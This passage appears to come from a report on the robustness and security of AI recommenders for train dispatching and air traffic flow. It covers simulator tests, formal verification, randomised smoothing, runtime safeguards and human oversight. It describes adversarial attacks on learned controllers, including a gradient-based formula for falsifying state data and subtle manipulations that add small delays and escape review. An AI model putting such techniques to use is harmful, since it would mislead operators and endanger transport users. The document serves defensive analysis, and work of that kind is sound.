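The transport experiments published in 2026 cover only parts of this table. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant railway study, used AI4REALNET funding to train agents in Flatland. One policy decides when each train may enter the network, and another chooses its route. The study tested the agents at five levels of difficulty, from 7 trains to 80, with 50 random episodes at each level.

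Castagna and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods, but they mean robustness to breakdowns and dense traffic. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and on average no more than four ended up in a deadlock. Many of the others never left, because the first policy held them back until too little time remained. The low deadlock rate is an achievement, but it is partly to be expected from a system that keeps trains off the tracks. A survival measure based on time to deadlock would also have to count cancelled trains.

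The harder levels have much denser traffic but roughly the same rate of breakdowns across the network. The study gives a malfunction probability of 1 in 900 with 10 trains and 1 in 7,200 with 80. If these are chances per train per step, both work out to an average of one breakdown on the network every 90 steps. Each breakdown holds a train for 20 to 50 steps.

These tests did not include false data. The agents exchange information about their planned paths, and Castagna and colleagues assume that this communication is flawless. They state that communication failures and deliberately false messages are outside the scope of the work. This is reasonable for studying scheduling, but it leaves the most obvious target untested, because one train that sent false information about its path could influence the decisions of every train that received it.

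Air traffic research has gone further with attacks, though mostly on keeping aircraft apart and hardly at all on managing flow. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked a learned controller at only a few time steps. One version of the attack tried to make flights less safe and the other tried to make them less efficient. It would be worth keeping these goals separate in any test of a flow tool, because a single reward that mixes safety with delay can't show which one an attack has damaged.

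The drone experiment by Zongo and colleagues comes closest to a perturbation agent in BlueSky. Their adversary uses a formula instead of a search. It takes the true state $S$ and moves every value by the largest allowed amount $\kappa$ in whichever direction lowers the expected future reward $V$:

$$\Xi = S - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla V(S))$$

Here $\Xi$ is the false state, $\nabla V(S)$ shows how the expected reward changes with each value in $S$, and $\odot$ means the calculation treats each value separately. If $V$ would be lower with a neighbouring drone 60 metres further east, the adversary reports the drone there. The calculation is fast enough to use at every training step, and Zongo and colleagues proved that the change it produces is close to the worst possible one when the allowed changes are small and $V$ varies smoothly.

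The gradient in that formula comes from the ordinary policy's estimate of future reward, which Zongo and colleagues froze before they trained the hardened policy. This kept the training stable, but the hardened policy learned to resist attacks aimed at the ordinary one. An adversary that studied the hardened policy might find different weak points. They also compared it only with an ordinary policy, so they can't rule out that training with simple random noise would have given some of the same protection with less effort. They tested robustness by measuring near-collisions and the smallest distance between drones, but they didn't measure how quickly safe spacing returned once the false data stopped.

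### What a test score leaves open

A test covers only the attacks that its designers thought to include. For random faults, testers can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a recommender completes $n$ independent random episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. That limit is roughly 8 per cent after 35 episodes, and lowering it to less than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

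The calculation doesn't work for attackers, because they don't choose their moments at random. Three thousand episodes without a failure are almost no evidence that the system would withstand someone looking for the one combination of delays that makes it fail. Testers can train stronger attackers, as Tjhay and colleagues did, but a failed attack may only show that the attacker needed more training. Mathematical proofs of robustness avoid this problem within their stated limits.

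Tests that repeat the training conditions can also overstate a system's robustness. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) studied learned coordinators for missions in which fires break out. One coordinator, trained with the fire always starting in the same place, performed well when tested with that starting point but became brittle when the fire started elsewhere. The paper concludes that performance under training conditions alone is an unreliable guide to operational performance. This applies directly to a dispatching agent trained only on Flatland's own kinds of timetable and breakdown.

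Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) deliberately simplified Flatland, the simulator they introduced in *Flatland-RL*, because complex railway simulators make it slow and costly to try new ideas. As a result, some settings have large effects with no clear counterpart on a real line. Castagna and colleagues ran every train at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with a peak of about 46 when speeds varied. Two older methods then scored worse than their developers had originally reported, which Castagna and colleagues attributed to the speed setting. If an ordinary setting can change the results that much, a robustness score from one configuration is a weak basis for predicting performance in a real control room.

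Even a perfect simulator would not show what score is good enough. According to the Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, Flatland's 2026 competition ranks entries mainly by normalised reward. That works for a competition, but the winner may still be unfit for use. No authority appears to have set a limit on how much delay a dispatching or flow recommender may cause under attack, or on how long it may take to recover.

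British researchers have used a pass mark from human training to assess AI programs on a separate task, controlling aircraft. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator with a set of regulator-certified scenarios. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, assessors judged two programs in three 30-minute runs each, and a separate assessor moderated the results, following the training college's procedure. The rules-based program, Hawk, scored higher for its controlling than the optimisation-based Falcon, partly because Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques trainees learn.

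An exam for trainee controllers is a sensible test for a program that has to work alongside them, but it rests on assumptions about how people fail. People rarely make a completely different decision because one aircraft's reported position moved by 60 metres, so examiners have no reason to check for this. With a learned model, it's one of the first things to check. A useful pass mark for a recommender would have to specify the attacker, the data the attacker can alter and the size of the changes, then set a maximum loss and recovery time for each case. The railway or air traffic organisation would have to choose those limits, since a simulator can't determine how many late trains are acceptable.

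## What a mathematical guarantee of robustness covers

A mathematical proof can cover every false input in a stated range at once, including those that a simulator test would miss. In the earlier example of two trains at a junction, simple arithmetic proves that no false delay under 20 seconds can reverse the recommendation. Proofs about real neural networks have the same aim, but the calculation is much harder because the scores don't change in a straight line as the input changes.

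### Two meanings of "certified"

This kind of proof makes a model "certified robust", but it is not certification by an authority. The word "certified" can make a recommender sound much more secure than it is.

Suppose a supplier proves that, in 900 of 1,000 recorded traffic situations, no error of up to 15 seconds in the reported delays could change its model's first choice. The proof would not cover the other 100 situations, an error of 25 seconds, or an intruder with a dispatcher's password. If the supplier advertised the model as "certified robust", a railway manager might mistakenly think that an authority had examined the product.

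A proof can still be useful evidence when a developer applies for approval. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that formal verification, the mathematical checking of a model, meets only some of the objectives. An authority would need other evidence for the rest.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

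The best-known proofs in aviation concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its horizontal logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

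In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that prototypes of these networks would never give certain kinds of bad advice. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail between the tested points.

Each network has 300 nodes that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If each node is fixed as on (passing numbers on) or off (giving zero), the network reduces to simple linear formulas, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, far too many to check. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the required property and fixes a node as on or off only when it has to. After it had fixed about a tenth of the nodes, the states of the rest could often be worked out from those. If the search rules out every possibility without finding such an input, the property is proved.

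| Required property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
| Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
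| Never a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | No answer for the one network tested | Timed out |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | False for the one network tested | 11.1 hours |

The input ranges were narrow. The second property applies only when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Both aircraft must also be flying fast and almost directly towards each other. At 1,900 feet the network may well give the right advice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

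The failed property was useful too, because the search produced an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Developers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether small input changes could alter the advice at five arbitrary points. For one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest range of changes and about four hours for a range ten times as wide. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee the results because the calculations used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

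### Verification in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on them. In 2017, the proofs of the first property in the table took an average of 2.7 hours per network.

The leading tools calculate upper and lower limits on the values each layer of a network can produce. If the final limits are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. Some benchmarks use much larger networks than ACAS Xu, which has about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers). One image classifier has 138 million, although some of its checks allow only one pixel to change. The difficulty of a check can depend as much on how far the inputs may vary as on the size of the network.

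Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, with one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. The researchers still call neural network verification an open problem.

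One remedy is for the tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for making such proofs smaller and tests it on ACAS Xu, but the proof-producing tool could handle only some of the competition's benchmarks.

Rounding also remains a problem. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another. A railway relying on a proof would therefore need to know whether its control room computers performed the same calculation as in the proof.

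When a property sometimes fails, researchers can estimate how often. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property, including in cases where an older method ran out of time. These bounds help with random errors, but an attacker can choose a rare input that causes a failure.

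Christensen and colleagues instead checked every point on a grid of possible encounters. Wherever the network disagreed with the original table, they stored the correct answer in a small table that the system checks before using the network. They call this combination a Safety Net. Their horizontal networks were right at 99.65 per cent of points on average, and the stored answers corrected the rest. For encounters that fall between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point.

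This matches the table at every grid point, and Christensen and colleagues argue that it meets several objectives in draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). But their system is a simplified, unapproved prototype. Each horizontal network covers 53,792 grid points, while the full ACAS Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion at a similar spacing.

### Randomised smoothing

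Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the majority choice. A small change to the original input barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. The method doesn't need to analyse the inside of the network.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the majority can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common choice has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the majority choice cannot change within the radius

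$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 90 per cent it gives about 1.28, and for 10 per cent about −1.28.

Suppose a railway adds noise of 30 seconds to the reported arrival times, and the model selects one train order in 90 per cent of the noisy copies and another in the remaining 10 per cent. Then $R$ = 15 × 2.56, or about 38 seconds. An attacker who falsifies one arrival time by 25 seconds cannot change the majority choice.

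However, the radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it applies to all the changes together. If an attacker shifts 100 arrival times by 10 seconds each, the total is √(100 × 10²) = 100 seconds, well above the radius of 38. The guarantee then does not apply, although the recommendation might still stay the same. With 100 equal shifts, the guarantee holds only up to about 3.8 seconds each.

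Smoothing doesn't necessarily make a close decision safer. In the first junction example, a false delay of 20 seconds made the two scores equal. With 30 seconds of noise on train A's delay, about 75 per cent of the copies would favour A, and the formula would give a radius of the same 20 seconds. Smoothing helps more when a network's boundary between choices is irregular, because it can smooth out places where a tiny change would reverse the answer.

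The developer also has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies favour one train order, the true share could be somewhat below 90 per cent. A developer who wanted 99.9 per cent confidence could claim a radius of only about 33 seconds.

More noise can widen the radius, but it also hides information the model needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49 per cent of test images when the total change was below 0.5. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range.

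A guarantee that an answer won't change can also apply to a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) starts with inputs that already fool a smoothed model and calculates how far they can move while the model keeps making the same mistake. If a train's reported position is already false when a recommender calculates its robustness radius, the result could be a guarantee that the bad advice will persist.

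The usual noise is also a poor fit for some railway data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this noise gives a guarantee of the same size in every direction, although newer variants allow different ranges for different inputs. A railway could use one range for delays and another for speeds, but adding random amounts makes no sense for data that records only whether a track is open or closed.

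### Guarantees over many decisions

A proof about one recommendation doesn't bound the total damage over a sequence of decisions, so researchers also try to prove a minimum total reward for the sequence.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several ways to do this. CARRL, from 2020, works out the lowest value each action could have within the allowed input error and picks the action with the best worst case. CROP, from 2022, can follow every sequence of actions that an attacker might cause. This gives a firm minimum, but the computation needed can grow quickly. If an attacker could cause either of two actions at each of 20 steps, CROP would have to follow more than a million sequences.

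Smoothing the whole sequence avoids that growth by giving the attacker one budget, $\epsilon$, for all the steps together:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2} \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the inputs at step $t$. Suppose a recommender makes one decision a minute for eight hours, and the total budget is 30 seconds. If an attacker changes one arrival time by the same amount at all 480 decisions, the guarantee holds only for changes of up to about 1.4 seconds each. If every decision uses 100 arrival times and the attacker changes them all equally, the limit falls to about 0.14 seconds.

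The guarantee weakens as the attacker's budget grows. Under one formula from Li and colleagues, false data can change the probability of any outcome by at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations into a probability. If a smoothed recommender keeps delays below an agreed limit in 95 per cent of shifts, 30 seconds of noise and a budget of 30 seconds reduce the guaranteed share to about 57 per cent. With the same noise and a budget of 100 seconds, it falls to about 5 per cent, which is almost useless. Other formulas can give better figures, but the guaranteed minimum still can't rise with the budget.

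Li and colleagues extended these guarantees to goals that penalise unpredictable results as well as poor averages. They tested the guarantees on three tasks far simpler than dispatching trains: a simulated moon lander, a pole balanced on a cart and a machine that needs repairs. Training the agent to avoid risk usually raised the guaranteed minimum, especially for larger attacks. In the repair task, a cautious agent repaired the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition was less likely to change the decision. An agent that was too cautious repaired it too early, and the guarantee became worse.

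*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) is the closest recent work to train routing. Four agents crossed an 8-by-8 grid, each seeing only its surroundings. With correct observations, 95.8 per cent of ordinary agents reached their goals, but only 2.5 per cent did so in the worst of 21 attack settings. Training against attacks, with an added incentive for a larger smoothing radius, raised the worst result to 77.5 per cent and left performance with correct observations almost unchanged.

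The 77.5 per cent figure is a test result and is not guaranteed. The average guaranteed radius was 0.141, while an attack changing all 75 of an agent's inputs by 0.2 would have a total size of about 1.73. The guarantee also applied only to a smoothed version of the agents, which reached their goals about 65 per cent of the time without any attack. Ahmed therefore recommends using the unsmoothed version and treats the radius as a check on training.

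The agents with the largest average radius, 0.207, were among the worst. Only 57.5 per cent reached their goals in normal conditions, and 0.8 per cent did under the worst attack. A large radius shows that a choice is stable, but the choice may still be bad. For example, a recommender that always recommended that every train wait would have an unlimited radius.

Having more agents also creates more chances for statistical error. Ten trains with 480 decisions each would need 4,800 separate guarantees. At 99.9 per cent confidence in each, up to about five could be wrong on average. A developer could demand higher confidence, but would need more samples or have to accept smaller radii.

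Another approach is to prove that a system that starts in a safe set of states will never leave it, however many steps it runs. The 2025 verification competition included nine control tasks of this kind, but the state in each was described by only two to six numbers. The state of a railway with 80 trains would include at least 80 positions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for proofs about a neural network together with the physical system it controls, in which four tools were run on 12 benchmarks. As of December 2026, no published proof appears to cover a learned recommender for a full railway network or for national air traffic flow.

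### What the proofs leave out

The survey by Wu and colleagues lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The robustness proofs described here deal with false observations, and only within a stated range. Several serious problems can leave such a proof mathematically correct but of little help:

| Problem | Why the proof does not cover it |
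|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | An intruder can enter values outside the range or change the advice after the model has produced it |
| Replaced model file | The proof applies to the original weights, not to the new ones |
| Poisoned training data | The proof describes the model as trained, including any bad habits it learned, and a hidden trigger may lie outside the range |
| Wrong specification | The model meets the requirement as written, but the requirement is mistaken or incomplete |

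Writing the requirement correctly can be difficult even for a small system. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable. The requirement had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, which meant that an aircraft already turning might be told to continue.

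A correct specification doesn't help if the system applies it to the wrong situation. A Safety Net that matches its table at every grid point will still look up the wrong answer if a false position sends it to the wrong point.

Dispatching also lacks a complete table of correct answers to check a model against. Developers could try to prove narrower properties, such as that a recommender never suggests sending a train over a track its data lists as closed. This would rule out one kind of bad advice, but the recommender could still suggest holding an express behind a freight train on an open track.

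## Safeguards outside the model: safety systems, human review and manual fallback

An AI system that only makes recommendations can't set a signal or turn an aircraft, so it may seem to need less security than a system that can. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* says that the AI in SMART, the FAA's tool for planning traffic flow, makes recommendations and people decide.

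The case for lighter security depends on three claims: independent safety systems block dangerous commands, operators catch bad advice, and staff can keep working without the tool. The first is largely true of commands that could cause collisions, but not of those that cause delays. The second has weak support, because people in one experiment followed more than half of the wrong advice they received. The third holds for most of today's tools, but traffic volume can drop sharply if staff also lose the systems underlying those tools.

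### What interlockings and collision warnings prevent

When a signaller requests a route for a train, the interlocking checks for other trains on the track, points in the wrong position and conflicting routes. It clears the signal only if it finds none of these. The checks are the same whether a person or an AI recommender proposed the route, so an attacker who controls only the recommender's advice can't use it to send two trains into the same section of track.

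The interlocking does not compare one safe order of trains with another. Suppose a freight train runs at 90 km/h and an express at 180 km/h over 60 kilometres of track with nowhere to overtake. The freight train needs 40 minutes and the express 20. If the freight train goes first, the express loses at least 20 minutes, but the interlocking still accepts every route involved.

Staff sometimes have to work around the interlocking. If a track detector fails, for example, they may authorise a train to pass a red signal under special rules and do some of the interlocking's usual checks themselves. Bad advice from an AI system is more dangerous then, and the dispatcher is also likely to be busy.

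Interlockings also supply data to recommenders. DB InfraGO's assistant ADA-PMB, for example, needs data on which routes signal setters have already set. It is safest if data can flow only from the interlocking to the recommender, for example through a data diode, a device that physically cannot carry messages back. If the link is an ordinary two-way one, an intruder who took over the recommender could try to reach the signalling network through it.

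The two systems can also go wrong together. If a faulty detector reports an empty track as occupied, the interlocking holds the next train and the recommender plans around a train that doesn't exist, so the dispatcher sees two systems that agree.

In air traffic control, a controller's advisory tool might use the same surveillance data as short-term conflict alert, so one false position could corrupt both the advice and the warning. The onboard collision avoidance system is more independent because it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft directly by radio. It would keep working if every ground network failed, provided that the other aircraft's transponder was on and reported the right altitude. But neither conflict alert nor collision avoidance considers how many flights are heading for a sector, so neither would stop a flow tool from overloading controllers or holding flights on the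 ground unnecessarily.

### Runtime checks in the KI-LOK project

Engineers can also add safeguards specific to an AI component. A runtime checker is a small program that examines each output while the system is running and blocks any that fail its tests. The German project KI-LOK tried this on a simulated train that drives itself through a shunting yard, where railways sort and rearrange trains. Its AI reads signals from camera images rather than dispatching trains, but developers could put similar safeguards around a recommender.

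Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined two layers in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*. One is a formal model, an exact mathematical description of the yard, its signals and points, and the train's steering rules. They wrote it in B, a method industry has used for more than 25 years to develop software and prove it correct. In earlier work, they verified the steering on the assumption that the AI read every signal correctly.

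Because the AI makes mistakes, the model also acts as a safety shield. It contains the position of every signal, so it ignores any signal the AI reports in the wrong place. If the AI fails to report a signal where there should be one, the shield stops the train.

The other layer is a certificate checker. For each signal it reports, the AI supplies the part of the image where it found the signal. The checker uses conventional image processing to look there for expected features, such as the right outlines, and rejects the report if it can't find them. Unlike the AI, the checker is simple enough for established certification methods.

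Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination:

| Safeguards | Runs without a safety-critical situation | Distance travelled, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield, with the checker ignoring stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |

Without safeguards, every run was safe because the AI reported a stop signal that wasn't there, so the train hardly moved. The shield let the train travel much further, but 86 of the 500 runs still led to a safety-critical situation. Adding the checker raised that number to 185.

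The checker removed every false report, but it also rejected many correct ones, including real stop signals. In some runs, the AI correctly recognised a signal that allowed the train to proceed, and the signal then changed to stop. The shield no longer applied, so if the checker rejected the stop signal, the train could run past it. When the checker no longer rejected stop signals, the share of safe runs was so close to the result with the shield alone that the difference could be chance.

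An extra safeguard can therefore add danger if it discards warnings it can't confirm. A checker for a dispatching tool would have the same fault if it ignored a track closure because the notice was in an unusual format.

None of these simulations included an attacker. The checker would be a weak defence against false data because it examines the same image as the AI, and a good forgery might get past both. The shield's map is a better defence because it is a separate source, so a signal hidden from the camera would still appear on it. The results are also preliminary. The simulation used images from videos of the track, chosen to match the train's position, and Gruteser and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet simulated real train rides. They also say that error rates still have to fall to meet certification requirements.

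A checker for a dispatching tool could test whether every track in a plan is open and recalculate the total delay. These checks would expose a tampered model that proposed impossible plans or understated their delay. But if the checker used the same false train positions as the model, it would confirm the wrong total.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whether someone catches an AI system's mistake depends on how visible the error is, how well the person can recognise it and whether they can act on it. The framework also warns of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

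No published experiment appears to have given train dispatchers or flow managers deliberately falsified recommendations. The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks, mostly with students as participants.

In two experiments, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked people to steer a simulated ship out of another's way. A program recommended a direction, and participants had eight seconds to act. The program's recommendation was wrong in 4 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often. The first experiment had 72 students. In the second, participants followed 75.3 per cent of the right recommendations and 56.6 per cent of the wrong ones.

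At those rates, a participant would reject about seven good recommendations and fewer than two bad ones, so roughly four out of five rejections would be mistakes. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that people are filtering out errors. Pharmer and colleagues found that people used the advice better when they knew beforehand which factors the program used. Showing the program's confidence in each recommendation didn't help.

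Pharmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a similar task. Participants followed 89 per cent of recommendations that agreed with the usual rule of turning right to pass behind the other ship, but only 63 per cent of those that broke it. An attacker's false advice to a dispatcher would probably also be more persuasive if it fitted a familiar rule, such as letting the faster train go first.

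The way a display presents advice matters too. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for targets using cues in an augmented-reality headset. They made errors about 30 per cent of the time without a cue, 60 per cent when an icon cue was wrong, and about 92 per cent when a cue pointed to the wrong place. Searching a scene is much simpler than dispatching, so the exact figures won't carry over, but they are a reason to test DB InfraGO's planned one-click acceptance with some wrong recommendations before dispatchers rely on it.

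Software can also mislead people by leaving something out. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation only highlighted aircraft that might come too close. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, it missed 6 of the 30 conflicts.

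The number of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups, but students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft at 450 knots flies about 1.5 nautical miles in that time. Students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale. This suggests that human review may be less reliable during disruption, when staff have the most to do and are most likely to want a recommender's help.

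Experience does not seem to remove the problem. In simulator tests, fully qualified controllers detected a particular conflict less often with an imperfect aid than with no aid.

Control rooms have habits that these experiments lack. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and spoke with 12 of them and with instructors at a training college. Controllers had learned where a tool was reliable and where it wasn't, a pattern that Procter and Rouncefield call its "trust contours". One controller considered 90 per cent of what a tool did "spot on" and was cautious about the rest. Another recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool displayed were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at ignoring the false ones.

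Controllers share this knowledge with colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, add that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt and are trained never to rely on tools alone.

These habits are a sensible defence against a tool's usual faults, though the two papers don't measure how many errors controllers miss. They are less useful against an attacker, who can corrupt advice in the situations where controllers have learned to trust it. Comparing tools helps only if they don't all use the same false data. A software update could also change where a recommender is reliable, so controllers would have to learn its weak points again.

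### Advice that is only slightly worse

An absurd recommendation, such as sending a train to a closed platform, contradicts something the dispatcher already knows, but one that adds a two-minute delay usually doesn't.

Suppose the best plan causes 20 minutes of delay and a manipulated plan causes 22. A dispatcher estimates both from experience, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 minutes, so the dispatcher would pick the better plan about 61 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. If the manipulated plan caused 50 minutes of delay, the dispatcher would almost always reject it.

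Dispatchers also get little chance to learn from such mistakes, because they carry out only the plan they choose and nobody sees how the trains would have run under the other one.

Reviewing many decisions together is more likely to reveal the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from checking individual outputs in real time. Suppose the delay after each recommendation has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the railway knows the normal average. If an attack adds two minutes to each delay, the increase in the average will be twice the standard error after 225 decisions, which is enough to justify an investigation. At 50 decisions a day, that takes less than a week.

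An attacker who corrupted only one decision in ten would raise the average by 0.2 minutes. The same review would then need 22,500 decisions, or well over a year. But this attacker would cause only a tenth of the delay, about 10 minutes a day instead of 100. Systemic oversight can therefore limit the damage from a subtle attack even if the attack takes a long time to find.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

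A fault in the telecommunications network that carries radar and radio signals left American air traffic controllers with unreliable equipment on 13 November 2026, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack.

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

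Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The attempts disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic and several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the disruption affected both primary and backup lines at times.

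The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the failure to the contractor's error and asked his department's inspector general on 2 December to investigate. He also acknowledged that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better.

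About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Pilots and controllers brought them down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. If those had failed, they could have used emergency frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from control towers, according to Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*.

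The effect on travel was much worse. More than 18,000 cancellations followed over three days, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November alone, though the ground stop did not cause all of them.

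Controllers could therefore finish the flights already under way, but they could not run a normal schedule, because each new departure would have added an aircraft to follow. An earlier failure in Dallas, in September 2025, shows how little traffic a workaround may support. Two cut fibre-optic cables disrupted the main and secondary data paths for radar, radio and computer systems. The FAA found another way to release flights from their gates, but CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* describes a letter in which an American Airlines executive called it extremely slow. American cancelled more than 530 flights that day.

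These failures also show that a backup is little use if it fails along with the main system. In Dallas, the two data paths failed together, and in November 2026 a backup line spread the flood. Demirjian's *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system* describes another case from September 2026, when a circuit failed at a regional facility and staff discovered that a construction crew had severed the backup fibre line. Airlines cancelled more than 430 flights.

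Using the same equipment in many places creates another shared weakness. On 13 November, a router that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier also malfunctioned, and the FAA disabled the suspect function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. An operator planning for the loss of a recommender should check for the same kinds of dependence. If the recommender and the older planning tool receive data over one network, a network failure could disable both. The telephones that staff would use instead might also depend on that network.

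The November fault was intermittent, which made it harder to work around than a complete failure. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*, cite a former FAA airspace manager who called it a rolling outage, which can affect control centres unpredictably. Staff can switch to a backup when a screen goes blank, but knowing what to do is harder when the data keeps disappearing and returning.

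The ground stop is poor evidence about the safety of AI. It came three days after the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres, which led to speculation that the two were connected. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026), in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, quote the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, as denying that SMART or its integration with FAA systems was responsible. If SMART played no part, the ground stop can't show that its advice is dangerous, or that it would be reliable under attack.

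The cancellations also suggest more disruption than losing a recommender would cause. Controllers need radar and radio for every aircraft, but SMART had covered the whole country for only three days, so staff could have gone back to planning without it.

That advantage may fade as people get used to the tool. In the UK, controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, and Procter and Rouncefield cite several warnings that skills decline when people only supervise. Regular drills would help with the skills, but they would not make up for any staff cuts. If a railway used a recommender to let one dispatcher cover an area that previously needed two, losing the tool would leave that person with twice the work.

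## What authorities require before approval

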